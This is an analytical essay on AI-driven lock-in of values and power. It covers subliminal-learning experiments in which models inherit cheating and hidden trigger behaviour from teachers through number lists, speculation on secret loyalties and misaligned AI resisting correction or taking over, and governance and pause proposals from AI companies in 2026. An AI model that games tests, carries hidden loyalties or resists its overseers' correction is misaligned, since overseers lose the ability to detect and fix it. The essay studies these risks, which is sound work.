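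In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill imagines Stalin training AI systems to imitate him closely and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with them. He thinks that regime could have lasted indefinitely without interference from abroad. But Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman point out that copies of a human mind could come into conflict, because each would pursue its own happiness. Copies of Stalin, for example, might each want to be in charge. A ruler would therefore be safer with AI systems designed to serve him than with ones that resemble him.

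A secure ruler might still change his mind. MacAskill expects this to happen less than it used to, because a global dictator would never have to listen to an opposing argument and might eventually be able to alter his own brain so that he could not doubt his beliefs. Some authoritarian rulers have changed course. Chiang Ching-kuo, who had once run Taiwan's secret police, ended 38 years of martial law there in 1987. But he was under pressure from an opposition at home and from the United States, and a ruler with AI soldiers and no foreign rivals would face neither.

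If rivals remain, they can change a regime without invading it. Caplan argues that Soviet party members lost faith in their system partly because they saw that people in other countries were richer and happier. AI officials might not lose faith this way, although a rival could try to hack them. But MacAskill argues that if defence became much easier than attack, several powers could each stay in place indefinitely. He acknowledges that past periods of defensive advantage have always been temporary, as when new weapons overcame castles and trenches.

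### How one model's values could pass to the next

AI companies write documents describing how their models should behave, then train the models to follow them. If AI systems did most of the research, they would also choose or write much of the training data, turn broad principles into detailed training rules, and grade the new model's answers. A grader with a slight preference for cautious answers would reward caution millions of times. The next model would probably be more cautious, though nobody had decided this, and would then help train its successor.

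Errors can accumulate in such a chain. Suppose a company trains a new generation every three months, and each time there is a 5% chance that some important value gets lost. After five years, or 20 generations, the value has only a 36% chance of having survived. If the company trained a new generation once a year, the chance would be 77%. Faster research therefore also means faster drift, unless somebody corrects the errors. If the company compared each new model with a stored original and caught 19 out of 20 failures, the chance of survival over 20 generations would rise to 95%. (This assumes that failures are independent and that the company wants to correct them.)

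#### Subliminal learning

Values can also pass between models through data that seems unrelated to those values. Alex Cloud and colleagues discovered this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. In the experiment, as described in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026), researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats, for example, and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard answers that contain anything except numbers and separators. Then they train a "student" model on the remaining lists, without the instruction about cats, and ask it for its favourite animal. Students sometimes answer with the cat. When Nief and colleagues repeated the experiment with wolves, the share of answers that mentioned wolves rose from about 9% to as much as 98%, depending on the set-up.

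In the same way, models can pass on more worrying traits than a taste for wolves. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) had models play chess against a strong program, which they could beat only by tampering with the game. The researchers altered a teacher so that it cheated almost every time, then trained students on 100,000 of its number lists. The students tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. Students trained on numbers from an unaltered teacher showed no increase.

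Dubiński and colleagues also trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a question included a woman's name. Its students, which had seen only numbers, did so 23.5% of the time, and never for questions with men's names or no names. A secret loyalty would have a similar form, because the model would behave normally until a particular situation arose. But the students followed the rule much less often than the teacher did (95.5%). They had also learned from the teacher's probabilities for each possible next number, which contain much more information than the numbers themselves. A student without these probabilities needed 50 times as much data and answered in French at most 17% of the time.

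Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues found it only when they trained a small set of added weights (LoRA), and it disappeared when they trained the whole model. It also mostly disappeared when they removed the standard instruction that had preceded every training example. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found the effect after training a whole model, though a very small one with 160 million parameters.

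The effect depends heavily on how closely the teacher and student are related, which is its most important limit for lock-in. Tang and colleagues compared their students with control models whose teachers had no special preference. When teacher and student started as the same model, 97% of the students exceeded every control, typically by 35 percentage points. When the two started with different weights and were trained on their data in a different order, 19% did, typically by less than one point. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, found no transfer between two unrelated families of models.

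A company that trains its next model from new random weights is closer to the case with little transfer. The hidden route therefore matters most between versions of the same model, such as when a company retrains an existing model on its own outputs. Dubiński and colleagues say they have not established that the effect matters in commercial training, but the experiments show that deleting every example that mentions an unwanted trait may not stop the new model from inheriting it. In a real company, the old model would also influence the new one much more directly, by writing the rules and grading the answers.

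#### Values nobody chose

The chess experiment also suggests how an aim that nobody wanted could spread. A model might learn during training that cheating on badly designed tests earns high scores. If it then produced data and grades for its successor, the habit could be passed on and grow stronger. The successor might not inherit exactly the same habit. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports experiments with 30 favourite colours, in which training a student model on a teacher's data could make it more likely to name a colour similar to the teacher's favourite. After many generations, models might have aims that neither their developers nor the earlier models had.

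People who noticed such an aim could retrain the model, as long as they were still in charge. The danger is greatest if they don't notice, or if the systems resist correction. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think that if people build ever more capable AI without learning to control its goals, misaligned AI systems will probably end up ruling the world. Humanity's loss of control would be permanent, but the AI systems' aims might keep changing. The systems would have to make sure that their successors shared their goals, and they might fail at this as people had. *AGI and Lock-in* leaves open whether stable institutions would be possible after an AI takeover.

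The leader's values could also outlast its lead. Followers train their models on the outputs of leading models, and these may acquire some of the leader's habits along with its abilities. Traits that aren't visible in the outputs seem to transfer only weakly between different model families, but a follower's model would easily pick up opinions and manners expressed in them. The follower could remove these later, so this influence would last only if nobody objected to it.

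### How institutions could last for millions of years

Rules have often outlived the people who made them, but usually because later generations chose to keep them. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that AI could remove the need for that choice. They claim that institutions run by AI could pursue almost any set of values for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. They mainly assess whether this is feasible and say little about how likely it is. The argument requires AI that can do every task about as well and as cheaply as a person, but it doesn't require superintelligence.

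#### Storing values exactly

Written constitutions leave many questions open, and nobody can ask the people who wrote them about inventions they didn't foresee. An institution could instead store an AI system that had discussed difficult cases at length with the founders. MacAskill compares consulting such a system to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton whenever the American constitution needs interpreting.

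A digital system can be copied without loss. If each stored digit has a one-in-a-thousand chance of going wrong, and the institution keeps three copies and uses the majority value, the chance of an error in that digit falls to about three in a million. With five copies, it falls to about one in a hundred million. More efficient methods exist, but all of them assume that errors are independent, so the institution would keep its copies far apart and replace any that a fire or an earthquake destroyed.

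Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman consider this step solid, and that seems right. But storing a rule exactly doesn't keep it in force. The Nazis never formally repealed Germany's democratic constitution of 1919, and its full text was available throughout their rule. A stored AI constitution could also survive word for word while everyone ignored it.

#### Interpreting and enforcing them

AI systems would therefore also have to enforce the stored values. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman admit that nobody yet knows how to give an advanced AI system exactly the goals its designers intend. They expect this problem to be easier for a dominant institution, because it could use slow, expensive methods and ban more capable AI systems that it didn't trust.

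The goals would also have to stay the same while the systems learned about a changing world. An institution could frequently reset its systems to an earlier, well-tested state. For an important decision, it could start several fresh copies of the original judge, give each a different summary of the facts, and let them debate. Other systems could supervise any that needed long experience and inspect their internal workings for signs of disloyalty.

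A majority vote among a thousand copies of one judge would correct random errors but not the blind spots they share. Fresh copies also depend on whoever briefs them. A judge from 2030 deciding a case in 2530 would have to learn five centuries of history from systems that had been running all that time and might have drifted. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest letting some copies decide how to brief the others, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. If a question kept leading the judges astray, the institution could forbid anyone from thinking about it, and in the extreme it could halt philosophy and technology.

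They are least certain about this part of the argument, because they cannot identify and rule out every possible source of drift. They still think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate the internal drift it wanted to avoid. This would be easiest for a society willing to stagnate, so the most durable institutions might also be the least attractive.

#### Resisting disruption

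An institution whose goals never changed could still be destroyed. One estimate puts the risk that a natural disaster permanently ends human civilisation at about 1 in 10,000 per century. If that risk stayed constant, civilisation would have only a 37% chance of lasting a million years. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman expect a civilisation of machines to be much hardier. It would be immune to ordinary diseases, and nuclear power could keep it running if an asteroid impact or a volcanic eruption darkened the sky for years.

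The threat from people depends on who holds power at the start. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman assume an institution whose military and economic dominance is uncontested, for example because most of the world's major powers agreed to create it. This institution could make enough loyal AI systems to detect any serious conspiracy. Their main doubt about this threat is hacking, since one attack might do more damage in a highly centralised world. Alien civilisations could also end the institution's dominance, but probably not for billions of years.

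This argument adds only limited support to the case for lock-in because it assumes dominance. It makes permanence plausible for an institution that already rules the world, but it doesn't show that a company with a four-month lead could create such an institution. Not every such institution would be a tyranny, since people could use the same methods to protect elections or basic rights and leave everything else open to change.

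### Who controls the leading companies now

If AI systems one day enforce somebody's values, the people who control the leading AI companies may have a large say in whose values they are. Anthropic disclosed how it is controlled in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed on 26 October before a planned sale of shares.

Anthropic plans to have five classes of shares and sell only one to the public. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, a company owned by the seven co-founders will hold one special share with 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. Each remaining founder has one vote on how to use it, so if a simple majority decides, four people could outvote all other shareholders. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which should have five trustees with no financial interest in Anthropic, holds another special share that lets it elect and remove a majority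 of the board, but NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that the trust has no direct power to dismiss the chief executive.

The trust is less independent of the founders than this suggests. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the filing to mean that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees support them, and that the trust will take control only once enough founders have left. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights through Founder LLC* reports that issuing more shares cannot dilute the voting power of either the founders or the trust.

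OpenAI began as a nonprofit. When it reorganised in October 2025, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept the right to appoint and remove the new company's directors. Such formal rights have failed before. In November 2023, the nonprofit's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, but nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. The board had the legal power to remove him but could not run the company without its employees. If AI systems did most of the work, the staff would lose this influence to whoever held the formal rights or the passwords.

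Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, compares Anthropic's plan with the arrangements of both founders and the New York Times. Zuckerberg holds a majority of Meta's votes but owns only a small part of the company. The newspaper is the more interesting precedent for lock-in, because it evidently shows that a well-designed company structure can keep one family in control for generations. The same family has controlled the paper since 1896, for much of that time through shares with special voting rights.

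All these arrangements exist under state law and work only while courts enforce them. A legislature could change the rules for companies, and a government could take over an AI developer in an emergency. The arrangements are therefore nowhere near lock-in. They matter because they determine who will decide whom AI systems obey if those systems become powerful enough to enforce anything. The people in control might then no longer need courts to enforce their authority.

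### How much this century might settle

In Forethought's essay, MacAskill expects the variance in the value of the future to fall by about a third this century. Variance measures how widely the possible outcomes spread, from terrible to wonderful, so a fall means that events have settled part of how the future will turn out. He attributes most of the fall to causes other than human extinction or AI disempowering humanity. The causes he discusses include AI-enforced institutions, concentration of power, immortality, the design of new beings, people's ability to rewrite their own preferences, and space settlement.

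MacAskill's figure of a third is less dramatic than it may seem, and we can't tell from it how likely he thinks complete lock-in is. Suppose the future will be either good or bad, with even odds today. The expected variance would fall by a third if there were a one-third chance that this century settles the matter completely and otherwise changes nothing. It would fall by the same amount if the probability of a good future were certain to shift to either about 79% or about 21%, with neither outcome locked in. MacAskill presents the figure as his view and gives no calculation for it.

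Influence that lasts for centuries but then fades would contribute almost nothing to this figure, because MacAskill is considering the whole future of civilisation. A short lead in AI could easily produce that kind of influence. For example, the leader might write the standards for AI systems in most countries, which might then keep them for two hundred years out of habit. Those countries could still replace the standards whenever they wanted, because software is as easy to overwrite as it is to copy. The influence would become permanent only if somebody gained the power to stop them from doing so.

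Space settlement is the mechanism for lock-in furthest from ordinary politics. MacAskill suggests that star systems may be much easier to defend than to attack, so whoever claims them first could keep them indefinitely. Launching small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way and to other galaxies might take only minutes or hours of the sun's total energy output. If so, an early advantage might matter for a very long time even if everyone behaved peacefully afterwards. But nobody knows whether defenders would have such an advantage, and a leader would have to build an industry in space before its rivals could.

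### Automated research or advanced AI in general

Most of these mechanisms do not require AI that does AI research. A ruler who wants to replace his army needs AI that can fight, keep order and run an economy. An institution that wants to preserve a constitution needs reliable AI judges and police. These systems would work just as well if human researchers built them over fifty years.

AI systems can pass on their values without automated research, as in the experiments with number lists, where people designed every step. But once AI systems write the training rules and grade the results, they have many more ways to influence their successors, and fewer people see what goes into a new model. MacAskill's other mechanisms depend on automated research mainly because he expects it to bring many new technologies within a few years, before governments can agree on how to use them.

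Automated research matters more for who can use these mechanisms first. If it gave one developer a large lead, that developer or its government might gain the world dominance that *AGI and Lock-in* assumes. Without such a lead, several countries would probably acquire AI soldiers and judges at about the same time. None of them could impose its constitution on the others, though each could still entrench itself at home.

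## Whether choices made in this period could change the outcome

A short period is a critical juncture only if the people in it could have chosen differently and a different choice would have changed the odds of the outcome. By August 2026, Claude was leading about a quarter of Anthropic's AI research, which makes the decisions of 2026 among the first that anyone can test this way.

| Date in 2026 | Decision or proposal | What it could change |
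|---|---|---|
| 24 February | Anthropic ties any pause to having a significant lead | Whether a leader spends its lead on safety |
| September | Anthropic's chief executive calls for a slower pace, and OpenAI pauses its most advanced training | The acceleration, and the size of the lead |
| 28 September | 22 researchers ask governments to monitor and limit automated research | The acceleration, and outside checks on the leader |
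| 29 September | Six companies sign a White House accord | Outside checks |
| 16 November | OpenAI signs agreements with four outside assessors | Outside checks |
| 30 November | Anthropic delays a training run and asks for a legal waiting period | The acceleration, and the size of the lead |
| 30 November | OpenAI proposes limits on how far AI may exceed people | The acceleration |

None of these would give rivals or the public wider access to a leader's best systems.

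### Spending a lead on safety

Anthropic once promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February, dropped that promise. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The condition makes some sense, because if a company stops while an equally advanced rival continues, the rival takes the lead. But it also makes pausing depend on a significant lead, and leads have been short.

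Anthropic did give up one lead, at least commercially, by holding back its Mythos model from February to June. In an October post quoted in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that this had probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". But a company can keep using a model that it doesn't sell. Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, commented in September that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding them would widen the gap between the leader's internal systems and everyone else's without slowing research.

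In September, OpenAI went further and stopped training and evaluating its most capable models while it worked on safety and security. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* mentions "a real competitive cost" but gives no figure. The company released GPT-6.2 Astra on 18 November, so the pause can't have kept it from the frontier for long.

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, to improve the model's security and alignment (how well its aims match what its developers intend). Smaller research projects are continuing, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Amodei called the delay of at least six weeks "very substantial", because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few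 months apart. Six weeks is about half of a three-month lead.

Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see training begin, and that Anthropic alone decides when the safety work is finished. Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in its October S-1, where a false statement would carry legal risk. The delay is therefore probably real, but rivals can't check how long it lasts, so it gives them little reason to pause too.

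### Slowing everyone at once

A company that pauses alone loses part of its lead, but a common limit would also slow its rivals. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed three steps: outside evaluators inside every frontier company, common limits among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments. He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were so weak that researchers could not learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. He argued that an extra year or two with the models of 2026 could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong. He warned that some forms of coordination between companies face legal obstacles and would need government support.

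In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls for a law that would set a "speed limit". He rejects a complete halt, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, a company that trained a much more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to develop the next frontier models. A qualified agency could extend the wait, and safety work would be exempt. Anthropic is trying out a 14-day version on itself.

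Suppose training takes 90 days and each generation of models does the research for the next. A 14-day wait before each new model starts that research would lengthen the cycle to 104 days and slow progress by about 13%. A wait of 60 to 90 days would lengthen it to between 150 and 180 days and slow progress by 40% to 50%. These are upper limits, because the previous model could continue the research during the wait. If leader and follower both had to wait, the time lag between them would stay the same, but the ratio of their capabilities would fall. A four-month lag means a tenfold advantage if three years of progress happen in one year, and about a threefold advantage at half that pace.

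OpenAI published its own proposal, by its chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman, on the same day. They want "evolving limits" on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people. Under their proposal, developers could pass each capability threshold only after showing that they have sufficient safeguards. At the first threshold, they would mainly have to show that they can still monitor their models. OpenAI suggests locating the thresholds by combining perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, with other tests.

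Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that OpenAI's proposal to limit how far AI can surpass people doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would verify compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who proposed the idea on 22 November, admitted that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and doesn't capture the gains from step-by-step reasoning.

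Unlike a waiting period, a threshold could either erase a lead or protect it, depending on who was better at monitoring. A leader that reached the threshold but could not show adequate safeguards would have to stop while followers caught up, whereas a leader that was also the first to pass the safety test could continue while the rule delayed its rivals. Exame's *Ritmo de evolução da IA pode se tornar incontrolável nos próximos anos* (2026) reports a related warning from Chan and colleagues, whose September paper includes limits on how far a model may advance in a given period, that a government could use badly designed rules to slow every company except its favourite.

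The governments that would have to enforce a worldwide limit rejected the idea in September. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump answered Amodei's first essay with "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's Global Times called the essay an attempt to preserve American hegemony.

A law that covered only American companies could shrink their lead over Chinese developers. Waits of 60 to 90 days would add up to six to nine months over three generations of models, and Amodei estimates that the American lead is rarely more than six to twelve months. The loss would be smaller than those figures suggest, because the previous models would keep working and Chinese developers that copy American models would slow down too. Amodei would add stricter controls on chip exports and on China's remote use of data centres.

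Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, doubts this is enough. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead allows. His group, the AI Futures Project, wants a pause in AI research as soon as possible, followed by a serious attempt at an international deal. If China refused, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing. This plan would change more steps of the lock-in argument than any other proposal here, but it depends most on governments that have just said no.

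### The case against restricting AI's use in AI research

Ball supports laws against letting AI systems develop their successors without practical human oversight. In Hyperdimensional, he argues that the danger is narrow and doesn't justify a ban on using AI to build better AI, which people in the field have done for years. He compares the fear of self-improvement to the climate movement, part of which he thinks moved from opposing carbon emissions to opposing energy use in general.

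Ball's case rests partly on the benefits a ban would sacrifice. An AI that is better at biology or chemistry could be dangerous, but it could also find new treatments and materials. If it finds a weakness in widely used software, the weakness already existed, and hostile states may have known about it. Ball also argues that a ban would make AI less safe, because every frontier company plans to use increasingly capable AI to monitor other AI systems, strengthen its security and study alignment. He thinks progress on safety might be impossible without AI as a tool.

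These are strong arguments against a ban, but they are weaker against Amodei's waiting period, which exempts safety work and only postpones the rest. The exemption may be hard to enforce, though. Ball notes that research on alignment and on how models work internally can also make models more capable, so a company could do a lot of capability research and call it safety work.

Ball is mainly concerned with whether people stay in control of AI, and says much less about which people would control it. The policies he supports, including embedded evaluators, audits and the disclosure of incidents, would help outsiders notice if one company was getting far ahead of its rivals, but would not slow that company down.

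### Letting outsiders look inside

The paper of 28 September by Chan and colleagues was unusual for its signatories, who include Pachocki, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI. InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026) summarises their recommendations. Companies would have to report how much of their research AI does, how fast it is progressing, how they divide their research spending and when they rely on AI for high-stakes research decisions. Sarma and colleagues found no systematic reporting on the first of these at present. Chan and colleagues also suggest placing auditors inside some companies, as American nuclear and banking regulators do, and making agreements with data centres so that a government could pause a particular project, which would let outsiders stop a leader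 as well as monitor it.

The next day, Trump and six AI companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes its four layers: controls inside the company, an internal team that checks them, an external auditor and an independent committee of the board. The accord doesn't create a common auditor or prescribe a testing method.

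OpenAI's agreements of 16 November with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire made the external layer more concrete. OpenAI offered them access to unfinished models, source code, training data and staff, depending on what each needed. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, gives Apollo's terms. Six of its people will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask them to remove confidential information, including evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

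In September, Altman promised evaluators "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four groups seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

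The assessments also address only part of the lock-in problem. Apollo will examine whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developers' intentions, which might reveal that a model had acquired aims nobody chose. The examination would be less likely to reveal a secret loyalty that the head of the company had ordered, because such a model would be doing what its developer intended. Apollo can report a problem but has no authority to stop a training run. Amodei's proposed law would give regulators that authority.

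Courts already have some power over AI companies. California sued OpenAI in the same week that the company's AI safety agreement was announced. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the state's attorney general, who counted 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". A court order would bind OpenAI in a way the agreement does not, though the case may take years.

### Sharing and secrecy

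Wider access to the leader's methods and models would make it easier for rivals to catch up and harder for one company or country to dominate. It would also leave the leader less time for caution. A company with a four-month lead can spend three months on extra tests and still be ahead. If its rivals learn everything it does within a month, it can spend only a few weeks on them. Under Anthropic's February policy, a company in that position might have no significant lead left, in which case it would not pause at all.

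Secrecy preserves the lead, but the public then has to hope the leader uses the time well. It can also intensify a race, since rivals who can't see what the leader is doing may fear the worst. Chan and colleagues warn that even the prospect of a decisive advantage could provoke an international conflict. Amodei recognises a similar tension in Anthropic's strategy. A leading company has more influence over how carefully others work, he writes, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi says the influence doesn't justify the acceleration, because Anthropic draws others into the race while its own safety standards remain inadequate.

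The trade-off is less severe for some kinds of information than for others. Training methods and model weights directly speed up a rival's research. Incident reports, monitoring techniques and measures of progress do so much less, and they make it easier to tell whether a competitor is really slowing down. OpenAI has decided to publish how its models' perplexity has changed over time, which shows its pace of progress without revealing its methods. But third parties can't verify the numbers because they come from OpenAI's internal code. Embedded assessors are another partial solution because they can inspect secrets without passing them on to rivals.

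Giving a regulator the power to stop a project would also limit the leader without helping its competitors, but it would shift some of the leader's power to the regulator. Freedom Bunker reports that Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, complained that Amodei wrote pages about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials who could switch it off. In a country where a coup from above is the main danger, a regulator under the president's control might make lock-in more likely.

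The trade-off matters less if chips limit research, because sharing methods would then neither spread power very far nor intensify the race very much.

### When the outcome is decided

All these proposals assume that the period in which AI takes over AI research is a good time to act. The decisive choices could instead come before or after it, or there might be no decisive period.

#### Before: data centres and laws

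Pachocki (2026) says in *An Alien Mind* that progress in machine intelligence comes mainly from growing computing power, and that better algorithms tend to come from those who have access to it. If he is right, companies and governments may largely have settled who leads when they decided where to build data centres and who could buy chips. Laws passed beforehand also matter, because a government that already has the authority to halt a training run can use it within days, while one that first has to pass a law may be too late.

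If this account is right, the ranking of developers by computing power should stay roughly the same throughout the automation of research. A pause would change the date of a breakthrough but not who led afterwards, and a company with better AI researchers but fewer chips would rarely overtake one with more chips. OpenAI's quick return after September fits this account, although one short pause is weak evidence. The rapid growth of computing capacity counts against the account, because early builders keep their advantage only if they keep building faster than others.

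#### After: armies and governments

A research lead doesn't by itself give anyone soldiers or officials. On a second account, the crucial decisions come when governments let AI do the work of soldiers and officials and decide whom it must obey. It would be good evidence for this view if several developers reached the same capability before any army relied on it, or if research leads came and went without affecting the balance of power. It would also be good evidence if countries with equally good AI ended up with very different governments because they had written different rules for it.

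Choices made during the automation of AI research would appear to matter if armies later bought systems whose loyalties or values came from models trained years earlier. Auditors could look for this by tracing particular traits through successive generations of one company's models. If the traits persisted despite attempts to remove them, those earlier choices would already have shaped what the armies received.

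#### Throughout: many small decisions

The events of 2026 so far best fit a third account, in which the outcome depends on hundreds of separate decisions. In ten months, companies dropped an old promise, paused and resumed training, and made new commitments that they can easily withdraw. Amodei calls Anthropic's latest measures experiments. If this account is right, a government should focus more on staying able to act than on finding the right moment. *Import AI 473* (Clark, 2026) describes a RAND strategy of this kind, called "Freedom of Action". It recommends that the United States invest in options such as visibility into computing power, tools for verifying agreements and emergency plans, because nobody knows which path AI will take.

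This account would gain support if later decisions kept reversing earlier ones without much difficulty, even after AI was doing nearly all the research. Evidence against it would be that reversals became rare, or that one decision, such as keeping a fully automated researcher secret, visibly determined who was ahead for years afterwards.

The ease of reversing choices in 2026 is only weak evidence that later ones could be reversed, because people still did much of the research and had time to reconsider. According to Exame, Chan and colleagues estimate that if nothing holds the process back, progress could become ten times faster in about a year and a half, so a year's research would take about five weeks. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) notes that automation may speed up AI's capabilities relative to both deliberation inside the company and society's ability to respond.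 If progress were ten times faster, a six-week delay would hold back research that now takes more than a year, and about two and a half years of progress at today's rate would occur between the meetings of a board that met four times a year.
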